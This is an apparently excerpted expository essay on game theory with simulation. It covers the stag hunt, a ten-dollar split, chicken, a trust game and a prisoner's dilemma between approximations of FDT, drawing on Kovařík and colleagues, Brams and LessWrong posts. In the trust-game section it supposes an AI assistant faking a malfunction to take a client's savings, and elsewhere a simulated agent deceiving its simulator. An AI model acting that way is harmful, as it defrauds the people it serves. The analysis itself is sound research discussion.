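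Yet the simulation did not harm A, given that B was going to hunt hare. Without it, A could still have got no more than 3, and might have hunted stag alone and got 0. Computing power puts A at a disadvantage only if B would have behaved differently towards a weaker partner. Suppose B recognises exact copies of itself and hunts stag with them by the symmetry argument, but uses the crude forecast for everyone else. A copy of B then gets 4, while the much more powerful A gets 3. This is the closest the stag hunt comes to the agent-simulates-predictor problem, but the cause of the loss is different. The predictor left the box empty because it understood how the agent would respond, whereas B hunts hare only because it does not understand how A would respond.

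| What B believes about A | B's choice | A's choice | Payoffs to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A will match** | Stag | Stag | 4, 4 |
| **A may match, and company is more than 75 per cent likely** | Stag | Stag if A simulates | 4, 4 if A simulates |
| **A may match, and company is less than 75 per cent likely** | Hare | Hare if A simulates | 3, 3 if A simulates |
| **A will hunt hare regardless** | Hare | Hare | 3, 3 |

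### Simulation as a move in the game

The analysis so far takes B's beliefs about A as given. If A chooses whether to simulate, we can use game theory to find which beliefs and choices are consistent with each other. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) turns any two-player game with finitely many actions into a "simulation game" by giving one player, here A, an extra action, "simulate". If A simulates, it learns B's action *b* and plays a best response. A then receives the most it could get against *b*, minus an amount *c* for simulating, and B receives whatever A's response gives it.

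Kovařík and colleagues discuss the stag hunt in only one sentence, so the figures below come from applying their definitions to Skyrms's payoffs. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |
| **A simulates** | 4 − *c*, 4 | 3 − *c*, 3 |

A cost below zero means someone pays A to simulate. Simulating then earns A more than 4 if B hunts stag and more than 3 if B hunts hare, so it beats both of A's other actions whatever B does. A therefore always simulates, and B, knowing this, hunts stag for 4 rather than hare for 3. This is the only equilibrium left. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally, in their Proposition 7, that with a negative cost the simulator always simulates, and the game becomes one in which the simulated player commits to an action first and the simulator responds.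 They note that subsidised simulation removes the stag hunt's suboptimal equilibria. These are mutual hare and, if the hunters can randomise, an equilibrium in which each hunts stag with probability 3/4 and averages 3.

A subsidy is an unusual assumption, but the effect would be the same if A simulated by habit. Kovařík and colleagues point out that discussions of Newcomb's problem usually fix the predictor's behaviour in advance, for example by having it always simulate and respond to the result. If B knows that A behaves this way, B knows that A will match its choice.

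### Why hare survives when simulation is free

The result changes when the cost of simulation is zero or more. By Proposition 12 in the same paper, an equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium after the simulator gains its new action if and only if the cost is at least as large as the value of information. This value is how much more the simulator would earn, on average, by learning the other player's action before choosing its own.

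Suppose B hunts stag with probability *p* in the stag hunt. If A learns B's action first, A gets 4 with probability *p* and 3 otherwise, which averages 3 + *p*. Without that information, A's best expected payoff is the larger of 4*p* from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare. The difference is the value to A of knowing B's choice. It equals *p* when *p* is at most 3/4, and 3(1 − *p*) when *p* is higher, so it is largest at *p* = 3/4, where it is 3/4. It is zero when *p* is 0 or 1, because A then knows what B will do without having to simulate.

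In the mutual hare equilibrium *p* is 0, so this equilibrium survives at any simulation cost, including zero. Mutual stag also survives, as does every pure equilibrium (one in which neither player randomises) in any game. The stag hunt's randomised equilibrium, in which the hunters sometimes choose different actions, survives only if simulation costs at least 3/4.

Both players hunting hare can still be an equilibrium outcome when simulation is free. A loses nothing by simulating, and if it always did so, B would switch to stag. But if A is sure that B will hunt hare, it gets 3 whether it simulates or simply hunts hare, so any mixture of the two is a best response. Suppose A simulates with probability *s* and otherwise hunts hare. B then gets 4*s* on average from stag and 3 from hare. B strictly prefers hare when *s* is below 3/4 and is indifferent at 3/4, so A can simulate up to three-quarters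 of the time without giving B a reason to switch. This is the same as the case of the unsure partner, with *q* = *s* and *r* = 0.

When simulation is free, though, the hare equilibrium does not survive small mistakes. Suppose B intends to hunt hare but has a one in a thousand chance of hunting stag by mistake. Simulating now earns A slightly more than hunting hare, because it lets A join B when that happens. A should then simulate every time, and B should hunt stag deliberately. An equilibrium is called trembling-hand perfect if it can withstand sufficiently small mistakes of this kind. Kovařík and colleagues show that when simulation is free, and no single action is best against everything the other player might do, the simulator always simulates in every such equilibrium. The stag hunt meets this condition because A's best action depends on B's, so both players hunt stag in every trembling-hand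 perfect equilibrium.

Hunting hare becomes stable again if simulating B subtracts any amount from A's payoff. If it subtracts 0.01 and B errs once in a thousand rounds, A gains only 0.001 on average from simulating, so A stops simulating and B has no reason to hunt stag.

A cost *c* between zero and 3/4 also creates one new equilibrium, but it is no improvement. A simulates with probability 3/4 and otherwise hunts hare, while B hunts stag with probability *c*. B gets 3 from either animal. A also averages 3, because the expected gain from catching B hunting stag equals the cost of simulating. Lowering the cost makes B hunt stag less often but leaves A's rate of simulation at 3/4, because A has to keep B indifferent between its two options and the cost does not enter B's payoffs. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that, between certain critical values of the cost, the simulator's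 behaviour in such an equilibrium stays the same and the simulated player's changes linearly with the cost.

Given these results, much depends on whether simulation costs a powerful agent exactly nothing or just very little. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, doubt that the simulated player could bring the cost down to zero in practice. Even if that player made its program easy to analyse and paid for the analysis, the simulator would be tempted to analyse it less thoroughly and keep some of the money. The cost might be tiny for an agent with enormous computing power, but even a tiny cost keeps mutual hare a stable equilibrium.

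### Choosing between the two equilibria

Both outcomes are stable, so equilibrium analysis alone does not settle which one B should aim for. The forum post *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* proposes that when all players value outcomes in the same way, each should follow the simplest equilibrium that gives everyone the highest expected payoff, and keep to it however their beliefs change during the game. The post suggests extending this rule to players with different interests, so long as some group of them can jointly secure the best possible outcome for each member. The extension covers the stag hunt, because hunting stag together gives both hunters 4, the most either can get, but not the prisoner's dilemma, where each player would do best by defecting against a cooperator.

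A commenter objected that "you can fail stag hunt" because players who each choose an equilibrium separately may end up in a poor one, but accepted that the extended rule would deal with this. An objection that is harder to meet is that following the rule may not be the best choice if the other players have already settled on something else. The post's author agreed that the rule justifies assuming that others follow it but doesn't make that assumption unnecessary, and admitted being very unsure about the whole idea.

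One-sided simulation removes much of this weakness for B. If B follows the rule in the hope of a good equilibrium, A will see this by simulating B and will hunt stag too, whatever rule A follows, if any. The rule is riskier for A, because A could compute that B will hunt hare and the rule would still require A to hunt stag alone. In an ordinary stag hunt, both players face that risk.

Still, this gives B no reason to hunt stag unless B is confident that A will simulate. Without that confidence, the rule has the same problem as Harsanyi and Selten's axiom that rational players choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium. It gives the desired answer but doesn't explain why B should expect A to accept it.

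### How much the assumptions matter

Kovařík and colleagues assume that simulation is perfect and reveals the exact action, even if the other player's program chooses at random. Only one player can simulate, and it always plays a best response to what it learns. The simulated player cannot tell a simulation from the real encounter, or at least cannot act on the difference. The simulator must also have the right program. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other player might supply fake code or change its program afterwards. Some of these assumptions matter less in a stag hunt than in other games.

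B's best choice depends partly on how accurate A's simulation is. Suppose that B hunts stag, but A's simulation wrongly shows hare with probability *e*, and A acts on the result. B then gets 4(1 − *e*) on average, which is more than the 3 it would get from hare as long as *e* is below 1/4. B therefore still does better by hunting stag if the simulation is wrong one time in five.

A also doesn't need to predict random choices. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues study a weaker form of simulation that reveals only the probability of each action a program might take. Suppose B submits a program that hunts stag with probability *p*, and A learns *p* but not the outcome. If *p* is above 3/4, A hunts stag and B averages 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + *p*, so B does best by setting *p* to 1. B isn't tempted to choose a lower *p* because B gains nothing by abandoning a partner who is hunting stag, whereas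 in a trust game B would be tempted to cooperate only just often enough to keep A's trust.

The weaker form of simulation does not remove mutual hare either. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that at any positive cost it preserves every equilibrium of the original game, including the randomised ones, because A learns nothing new by inspecting a program it already expects. They also study coordination games, in which the players get nothing unless their choices match. In those games, simulation creates equilibria that are better than the worst randomised equilibrium, but none better than coordinating on the players' best outcome. The stag hunt is not strictly one of these games, since a hare hunter gets 3 even when the choices don't match. But simulation has a similar limit there, because neither player can get more than the 4 each gets from mutual stag.

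Deception is also a smaller danger. If B could detect that it was in a simulation, it could show A a choice of stag and then hunt hare. With Skyrms's payoffs, B would earn 3 by doing this and 4 by hunting stag, so it has no motive to mislead A. A would still suffer if B's program accidentally behaved differently in a simulation.

The assumption that A always best-responds has larger consequences. It guarantees that A will follow B to either stag or hare, and it excludes an A that commits in advance to hunting stag whatever it computes B will do. The assumption that only A can simulate the other player also matters, because if B could simulate A too, neither would clearly be the leader.

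### People hunting with a program

People cannot run each other's programs, but they reason about how a partner reasons. *Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) tested this with a stag hunt on a grid maze. Six young adults each played 40 rounds with a computer-controlled hunter. *Computational and dynamic models in neuroimaging*, a later review, reports that nobody told the subjects they were playing with a computer or that its depth of reasoning sometimes changed.

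The maze contained two rabbits, which stayed still, and one stag, which tried to escape. A hunter caught a rabbit by moving onto its square and earned 10 points. To catch the stag, both hunters had to move next to it, and each then earned 20. The stag moved first in each turn, then the subject, then the program. Each hunter started a round with 15 extra points and lost one each turn. A round ended when a hunter caught something or the turns ran out, and the turns ran out in only 4 of the 240 rounds.

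The program alternated between two strategies in blocks of ten rounds. In one, it went for a rabbit unless both hunters were already close to the stag. In the other, it chased the stag even when a rabbit was nearby. Yoshida and colleagues describe these as policies of different order. A first-order hunter ignores the other hunter's goals and treats its movements as random. Each higher-order hunter plays the best response to a hunter one order below. The rabbit-seeking strategy was first-order and the stag-seeking strategy was fifth-order.

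In this maze, low-order hunters generally go for rabbits and high-order hunters for the stag. A first-order hunter assumes its partner moves at random, so it sees little chance that the partner will help surround the stag. A higher-order hunter expects its partner to head for the stag too, and will sometimes take a longer route to approach the stag from the other side.

Yoshida and colleagues asked which of 16 models best predicted the subjects' moves. In eight, the subject kept to one order throughout, while in the rest the subject inferred the program's order from its moves and played one order above it, up to some limit. The models with inference fitted better, and in the best of them the subject could recognise partners up to order 5. In a typical subject's record, the estimate of the program's order changed with the program, and the subject's own policy stayed one order above that estimate.

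This is good evidence that these subjects adjusted to their partner, but it comes from pooled data on only six people. The figure of 5 may reflect the experiment as much as the subjects, since the program never went above that order and nobody needed to go beyond order 6 to respond to it. The result comes from comparing models, so it doesn't directly measure how often people would choose stag in a single encounter. The payoffs also favoured stag more than those in Skyrms's game. If we ignore time, a stag worth 20 is a better choice than a rabbit worth 10 when the partner is more than 50 per cent likely to help, whereas Skyrms's game requires more than 75 per cent.

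Yoshida and colleagues also considered whether kindness could explain the same behaviour. Hunters who value their partner's reward as well as their own can behave exactly like sophisticated, selfish hunters, even if they do not think about their partner's reasoning at all. But if the partner changes, a hunter who reasons about the partner will adapt, while one who merely has generous preferences will carry on as before. The models with inference fit better, which favours the explanation that hunters reason about their partners.

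Simulating a partner differs from reasoning deeply about it. A hunter who reasons to order 5 has a general theory of how hunters think and uses the partner's moves to estimate the partner's depth of reasoning. In one of the paper's computer-generated games, two such hunters needed about 20 moves to identify each other's depth. A simulator runs the partner's actual program, so it learns the partner's choice without observing any moves, even if the program follows no recognisable theory. But it gains no special insight into what the partner believes about the simulator unless it also examines how the program reached its answer.

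The two also place different limits on the weaker player. In the model of Yoshida and colleagues, a hunter cannot represent the goals of a partner who reasons more deeply than its own limit allows. B, however, can know that A will match its choice even if it cannot follow any of A's reasoning. Reasoning more deeply would not give B that knowledge. With Skyrms's payoffs, if the chain of reasoning starts from a hunter who chooses at random, hunters of every order choose hare. Higher-order hunters reach the stag in the maze because its payoffs are different and the hunters can see each other approaching over many turns.

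The subjects in the experiment were closer to A's position than to B's. They predicted their partner's choice and responded to it, and most of the evidence is about how well they did so. The program did not simulate them, and they had no reason to think it would copy their choice. An experiment on B's position would have to tell people that their partner will know their choice before making its own, and vary how confident they can be of this. With Skyrms's payoffs, people who expected an uninformed partner to choose hare should switch to stag once they are more than 75 per cent confident that their partner will know their choice.

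## Dividing ten dollars, chicken and a trust game: who gains from simulation

In a stag hunt, a weaker player who knows its partner will simulate it can steer the pair to the outcome they both prefer. When the players want different outcomes, the weaker player can use the same knowledge to take most of the gains.

Soares and Fallenstein show this with a game they credit to Slepnev. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives as many dollars as it wrote down. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The agent can simulate the human in full, while the human has only heard that the agent is a very powerful predictor. He reasons that if he decides on 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1. So he writes 9 and gets nine dollars, while the agent writes 1 and gets one dollar, despite having far more computing power.

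Once the agent has computed that the human will write 9, its best response is to write 1, which earns it $1. Writing 0 earns nothing, and anything higher than 1 takes the total above 10. An agent that chooses by proof also writes 1, because $1 is the highest payoff it can prove. The human doesn't write 10 because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to write 0.

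Without simulation, equilibrium analysis gives no reason to expect this split over any other. Any two numbers that add up to 10 are an equilibrium, including 5 and 5, because a player who wrote more would get nothing and a player who wrote less would get less. With simulation, the human can pick the equilibrium he likes best because his choice logically comes before the agent's.

### What the weaker player has to know

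As in the stag hunt, the weaker player does not need to simulate the stronger one. If the human knows that the agent will find out his number, by whatever means, and respond to it, he can work out from the payoffs that it will reply to any number up to 9 with 10 minus that number.

Gram_Stone's LessWrong post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a smaller version of the game. A commenter objected that the human must be a perfect predictor too, since he correctly foresees that the agent will write 1. Both predict correctly, but the agent knows the one number the human will write, while the human knows a rule that gives the agent's reply to every number, so he can choose the number whose reply suits him best. Gram_Stone compared this to the difference between running a program and reasoning about how it must work. Slepnev replied that his 2011 model makes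 the distinction precise, because one can prove that the two agents behave differently.

The human takes a risk by writing 9 if he is unsure whether the agent will simulate him. Suppose he thinks it will do so with probability *q* and will otherwise write 5. Writing 9 then earns him 9*q* on average, because he gets nothing if the agent writes 5 and the total exceeds 10. Writing 5 earns him 5 in either case, so he should write 9 only if *q* is above 5/9, or about 56 per cent.

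### Chicken and the paradox of omniscience

In Gram_Stone's version, the players write numbers from 0 to 3, and the total must not exceed 3. The choices that matter are 1 and 2. If both players write 1, each gets $1, and if both write 2, neither gets anything. If one writes 1 and the other writes 2, each gets the number of dollars it wrote. Gram_Stone presented this as a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, with 2 as defection. Commenters pointed out that in the prisoner's dilemma defecting pays more whatever the other player does, whereas here the best response to a 2 is a 1. That makes the game much closer to chicken.

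In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each chooses to swerve or drive straight. The table ranks the outcomes for each driver from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the stronger agent, A, first and the weaker agent, B, second.

| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A drives straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If A simulates B and plays its best response, it will do the opposite of whatever B does, so B drives straight and A swerves. The political scientist Steven Brams analysed this case long before anyone proposed the agent-simulates-predictor problem. In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, a chapter of his book *Superior Beings* (1983), an ordinary person plays against a superior being who knows in advance what the person will do. If the person knows this, the being gets the worse outcome in chicken. Brams called this the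 paradox of omniscience.

He also counted how often this happens among the 78 structurally different games in which two players have two choices each and rank the four outcomes without ties. In chicken and five others, the being's omniscience and the person's awareness of it together produce an outcome that is best for the person but not for the being. The count leaves out games that would have reached that outcome anyway because a player has a dominant strategy, a choice that is better whatever the other player does.

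In two other games, the person gets only the second-best outcome and the being does worse still, although another outcome would be better for both. If the person made the choice that could lead to that outcome, the being would know and would switch to its own favourite, leaving the person worse off. The person foresees this and makes the other choice, so omniscience hurts the being by making it impossible to trust.

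Brams's count depends on which player ends up with the higher-ranked outcome, so it misses some games in which the stronger player only loses part of what it would have had. Kovařík and colleagues give an example they call the commitment game. A's payoff again comes first.

| | B chooses left | B chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A chooses down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

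If A cannot simulate, B chooses left, which gives B a higher payoff whatever A does. A then chooses down, so A gets 2 and B gets 1. If B knows that A will simulate, B chooses right, because A will respond to right with up, which gives B 2, and to left with down, which gives B 1. A's payoff therefore falls from 2 to 1. This outcome is a second equilibrium when simulation is free and the only equilibrium when someone pays A to simulate.

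The harm to A in chicken is harder to measure because chicken has several equilibria without simulation. Either driver may be the one who yields, or both may choose at random. Kovařík and colleagues point out that paying A to simulate leaves only the equilibrium in which A yields. A does worse there than in either of the others. A driver who swerves is better off if the other swerves too, and with the ranks as payoffs, drivers who each swerve half the time average 2.5, whereas a driver who always yields gets 2. Kovařík and colleagues instead treat the random equilibrium as worse for both players than either of the others, which would mean A could gain from its removal, but that ranking holds in some similar games and not in chicken. If simulation is free but nobody pays A to use it, the equilibrium in which B swerves survives, since B may expect A to drive straight without simulating.

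B's advantage also depends on how reliably A predicts. Brams and Kilgour, in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, consider a predictor who is right with some probability *p* above 1/2 and an opponent who knows *p* but not the prediction. In chicken, with the ranks as payoffs, B gets 4*p* + (1 − *p*) on average by driving straight and 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) by swerving. Driving straight is better whenever *p* is above 1/2, but a worse crash raises that threshold. If a crash is worth −100 instead of 1, *p* has to be above about 98 per cent.

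Brams's own remedy, the theory of moves, changes the rules so that the players' first choices determine only where they start, and they can then move and countermove in turn. If both look far enough ahead, the outcome in which both swerve is stable. This may suit a long conflict between states, but it does not help in an encounter that ends with the first choices. Brams also found six games with a second paradox, which such moves may not resolve.

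### A weak player in a repeated game

Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded versus unbounded rationality: The tyranny of the weak*, found a similar advantage for the weaker player in games that the same two players repeat many times. One player is fully rational, while the other can use only the strategies of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The automaton's current state determines its move, and the opponent's move determines its next state.

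Gilboa and Samet also require the automaton to be connected, meaning that it can reach any state from any other. This rules out a machine that punishes its opponent forever for one early move, so the rational player can risk experimenting while it learns how the machine behaves.

Gilboa and Samet show that the rational player then has a dominant strategy, which it can use against any automaton it faces. In some games, the weaker player can exploit this to "blackmail" the rational one. In repeated chicken, for example, a single-state machine that always drives straight is connected, and the best long-run response is to swerve every time. If the weaker player knows that its opponent will work this out and adapt, it can choose that machine and get its favourite outcome round after round.

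The rational player in this model doesn't run the other player's program but can learn about it from the machine's moves. As in the ten-dollar game, the weaker player gains an advantage from knowing that its opponent will adapt to whatever it does. But this result doesn't hold in all games. Gilboa and Samet prove that in a repeated zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the rational player can in the long run hold any finite automaton to its security level, which is the most a player can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does.

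### When only the simulator gains

Kovařík and colleagues have a corresponding result for simulation in zero-sum games played only once. In their example, a guessing game, both players pick a number from 1 to *N*. If the numbers match, the simulated player pays the simulator 1, and otherwise the simulator pays 1. With ten numbers and no simulation, the simulator matches one time in ten and loses 0.8 on average. If it can simulate for free, it matches every time and wins 1.

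They prove that in any zero-sum game, at any cost of simulation, the simulator does at least as well with the option to simulate as without it, and the simulated player does no better. The simulator can always use its old strategy, which guarantees what it got before. The simulated player can't profit from being predictable, because the simulator's best reply is always the worst one for the simulated player. In the ten-dollar game, by contrast, the human could profit because the agent's best reply to his 9 was also the reply he wanted.

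### A trust game that simulation improves for both

In some games, both players have a reason to want simulation. In Kovařík and colleagues' main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble to manage the money. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble could instruct it to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Alice can trust Bobble or walk out. Bobble has shared part of the assistant's source code, so Alice can also pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the assistant and then trust it only if it will cooperate. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

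| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, Alice walks out in every equilibrium and both get nothing. Bobble would defect against anyone who trusted it, and Alice needs to be at least 80 per cent sure that it will cooperate before trusting is worth the risk.

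The last row adds a better equilibrium. Suppose Bobble defects with probability *d*. Alice earns 25 − 125*d* on average by trusting blindly and 18 − 25*d* by simulating. These are equal when *d* is 0.07, so she is then willing to do either. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating, whether or not Alice simulates. If it defects, it gets 150 when she trusts blindly and nothing when she simulates. It is therefore indifferent between cooperating and defecting if she trusts blindly one time in six and simulates otherwise.

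In this equilibrium, Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and Bobble defects in 7 per cent of cases. Alice averages 16.25 and Bobble averages 25, whereas both get nothing if there is no deal. Bobble succeeds in taking the money only when it defects and Alice trusts it without simulating, which happens about once in 86 encounters. The equilibrium without a deal still exists, so simulation makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

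Alice bears the whole cost of simulation and all the remaining risk, so a cheaper programmer would help only her. If the simulation cost $1,000, Bobble would defect 1 per cent of the time and Alice would average 23.75, while Bobble would still average 25. If it cost more than $20,000, she would do better to walk out.

Kovařík and colleagues extend the result to what they call generalized trust games, in which both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to an action first and the simulator then responded. Every such game has an equilibrium with simulation that is better for both players than all the original ones, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount and that any replies equally good for the simulator are also equally good for the other player. Chicken does not qualify, because B's commitment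 to drive straight makes A worse off than the equilibrium in which B yields.

### A password that simulation reveals

Simulation can also prevent a deal that would have worked without it. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, one player invites the other to join a startup. If the other agrees, each earns 100. The partner then protects the profits with a four-letter password. The proposer can leave the account alone or make one guess at the password. A correct guess gives the proposer 200 and the partner −10. A wrong guess sends the proposer to jail, for a payoff of −999, and gives the partner 123.

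There are 456,976 possible passwords, so a proposer who cannot simulate the partner has almost no chance of guessing correctly and leaves the account alone. Both get 100. A proposer who can simulate the partner cheaply will learn the password and take the money. The partner foresees this and turns down the startup, so both lose the 100 they would have earned. Both players would therefore prefer simulation to be too expensive to use.

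The proposer would gain by promising not to look, if the partner could believe the promise. The same problem arises in Brams's two further games, where the weaker player avoids a choice because the stronger player could take advantage of it. With the weaker form of simulation, which reveals only probabilities, a randomly chosen password would stay secret and the startup would go ahead.

Sometimes an intermediate simulation cost is better than the lowest or highest possible one. Kovařík and colleagues construct a game that is unfair to the simulator if it never simulates and unfair to the simulated player if the simulator always does. Each player can also refuse to take part. Neither can profit unless the cost is intermediate, so that the simulator simulates only some of the time.

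### Whether the weaker player has made a commitment

Several commenters on Gram_Stone's post thought the ten-dollar game had little to do with prediction. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and conflict, had already argued that a player can gain in a negotiation by visibly giving up some of its options. If one player writes 9, shows it to the other and leaves the room, the other will write 1, however little computing power either of them has. On this view, the human in the ten-dollar game has made the same kind of commitment.

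One commenter replied that the human had only chosen a number, as every player must, which is not a binding commitment. The commenter who had raised Schelling's point answered that the effect on the game is the same, because the human's reasoning narrows down what the other player thinks he might do.

That answer is right about the payoffs if the stronger agent is certain to simulate, but less accurate when simulation is optional. Kovařík and colleagues compare their model with Stackelberg games, the standard model of commitment, in which the follower always sees what the leader has committed to. In a simulation game, the follower decides whether to pay to simulate the leader, and the leader does not know whether it has. This is why Bobble still defects 7 per cent of the time. If Bobble could bind itself publicly before Alice decided, it would commit to cooperate, and she would get 25 instead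 of 16.25.

Weaker players also differ in what their choices depend on. Someone who has bound himself to 9 will write 9 whoever the opponent is. Gram_Stone thinks it is rational for the UDT agent to give way to a similar opponent, a program that always defects. Another commenter gave the example of a rock resting on the accelerator, which beats any intelligent driver at chicken. No decision theory could get more out of such opponents, and foreseeing what they will do is an advantage because it prevents a crash.

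Unlike the rock, the human chooses 9 because he expects this particular agent to reply with 1. If he expected the agent to write 5 regardless, he would write 5 himself. The agent therefore loses $4 because of its habit of simulating its opponent and then playing the best response. Schelling's point explains why the agent gives way once it has computed the 9, but not why the human chose 9.

In the stag hunt, a weaker partner that hunts stag relies on the same habit in the stronger agent, but there the habit doesn't hurt the stronger agent. The stronger agent joins in and gets 4, the most it can get in that game, so it would have no reason to change how it responds even if it could do so before the hunt. In the ten-dollar game, the stronger agent would rather have the human believe that it refuses small shares. But if he wrote 9 anyway, it would lose the remaining dollar by refusing.

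## A prisoner's dilemma between two approximations of one theory

In the ten-dollar game, the human gains because his opponent can compute his choice. Agents can also be unequal when neither can compute the other's choice. For example, two programs might follow the same decision theory, but one might have more computing power and so approximate it more closely. Neither has to treat the other's choice as fixed, but they are not copies, so the symmetry argument for identical twins does not directly apply.

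The prisoner's dilemma is a hard test of how much of that argument is left, because a player who sees no connection between the two choices will defect. Each player again gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

### Two programs, two nodes

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a graph to describe how an agent weighs its options. The nodes stand for facts, and the arrows show which facts depend on which. A causal decision theorist evaluates an action by setting the node for her own physical act and recalculating everything downstream of it. An FDT agent instead sets the node for the output of its decision procedure. For identical twins, both acts are downstream of that same node, so setting it changes both and gives the same result as the symmetry argument.

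The LessWrong post *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* argues that this graph is wrong for almost any real pair of agents. An agent with limited computing power cannot follow UDT or FDT exactly. It might estimate expected payoffs from a random sample of outcomes, or use rules of thumb where planning would take too long, and another agent would probably take different shortcuts. The post treats a decision procedure as a table of its actions in every possible situation, so two procedures that differ in even one entry need separate nodes.

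The post's graph has the ideal theory at the top. Arrows run from it to each agent's approximation and from each approximation to that agent's act, but no arrow connects the two approximations. If an agent sets the output of the procedure it actually runs, only its own act changes. The partner's probability of cooperating stays fixed, so FDT recommends defection by the same calculation as causal decision theory.

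The post compares this to a causal decision theorist who believes that a perfect physical copy of her is her, and that her own act therefore determines what the copy does. She would cooperate with the copy, but if their rooms differed even slightly in colour, the copy would no longer count as her and she would stop cooperating. According to the post, cooperation based on identical programs is fragile in the same way.

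The partner might use exactly the same approximation. With these payoffs, that possibility justifies cooperating only if its probability is above one half. The post argues that the probability will be far too low, because there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference is enough to separate two of them.

### One's own choice as evidence

The alternative is to keep the graph but replace FDT's logical counterfactuals with conditional probabilities. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a program returned something other than what it does return. With conditional probabilities, an agent instead estimates how likely its partner is to cooperate, given that its own procedure returns "cooperate". Both approximations derive from the ideal theory, so the output of one is evidence about the output of the other, even though neither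 affects the other.

Let *m* be the probability that the partner's choice matches the agent's, whichever choice the agent makes. Cooperating yields 2 if the choices match and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2*m*. Defecting yields 1 if they match and 3 if they don't, for an average of *m* + 3(1 − *m*) = 3 − 2*m*. Cooperating is better when *m* is above 3/4.

The post gives no figures for *m*, but its assumptions allow an estimate. Each agent does what the ideal theory recommends with some probability, which might depend on its computing power, and the two agents make their errors independently. Call these probabilities *a* for the stronger agent and *b* for the weaker one. If neither agent has any idea beforehand which action the theory recommends, their choices match when both are right or both are wrong, so

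*m* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

| Stronger agent's accuracy (*a*) | Weaker agent's accuracy (*b*) | Chance of matching (*m*) | Cooperating pays | Defecting pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.9** | 0.9 | 0.82 | 1.64 | 1.36 |
| **0.99** | 0.9 | 0.892 | 1.78 | 1.22 |
| **0.99** | 0.75 | 0.745 | 1.49 | 1.51 |
| **0.99** | 0.6 | 0.598 | 1.20 | 1.80 |

As long as both agents are right more than half the time, *m* is never higher than the weaker agent's accuracy. If that accuracy is below 3/4, the stronger agent cannot make cooperation worthwhile by computing more.

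Agents could raise *m* by sharing conventions for approximating the theory, so that they tend to make the same mistakes. But the stronger agent would then have to use a less accurate method than it is capable of using. It might accept this if it chose its method from a standpoint where it did not yet know which of the two agents it would be. The post's author doubts that an agent would want to do this, because its decisions would be less accurate.

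A weak agent might also fail to account for the correlation. Working out every correlation takes a lot of computation, and in most situations an agent loses little by considering only the effects of its acts. According to the post, a low-powered evidential agent might therefore behave much like a causal one and defect.

The agents may not be similar to begin with. Two developers might give their AI systems different starting principles, which the systems then refine by themselves, and the post accepts that the correlation could be much lower in that case. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* likewise finds no strong reason to expect advanced AI systems to converge on sufficiently similar decision procedures. This uncertainty about *m* is a problem for any agent that hopes to cooperate because the other agent resembles it.

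### Screening off

Now suppose the stronger agent can simulate the weaker one. Its own choice then stops being evidence about its partner's.

Suppose two newspapers report the result of the same football match. If one reports a home win, the other probably does too. But someone who has already read the second newspaper learns nothing more about what it says by reading the first. A fact screens off a piece of evidence if, once we know the fact, the evidence no longer changes the probability we are interested in.

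The simulation screens off the agent's own choice in the same way. If it shows that the partner cooperates, the partner cooperates with probability 1 whatever the stronger agent does, so cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 3. If it shows that the partner defects, cooperating yields 0 and defecting yields 1. The earlier calculation's assumption that the partner would match either choice with the same probability *m* no longer holds, because a partner known to cooperate matches the agent only if the agent cooperates too.

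The stronger agent therefore defects whatever it learns. If the weaker agent doesn't expect this and cooperates, it gets 0 and the stronger agent gets 3. If the weaker agent does expect it, it defects too, and both get 1. Without the simulation, two evidential agents with accuracies of 0.9 would each expect 1.64 from cooperating. If the weaker agent could tell whether the stronger agent had run the simulation, the stronger agent would be willing to give up as much as 0.64 of its payoff to avoid running it.

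Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar criticism of evidential decision theory using a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. An evidential agent that sees the million takes both boxes, because its choice is no longer evidence about what they contain. The predictor foresees this and doesn't put the million in, so the agent would pay to be blindfolded. An FDT agent that sees two full boxes takes only one, because the predictor's decision depends on what the agent's procedure returns in that situation. This reasoning would not give FDT a reason to cooperate in the post's version of the prisoner's dilemma, where the partner's choice does not depend on the agent's procedure. It would apply only if the partner chose by reasoning about how the agent would respond.

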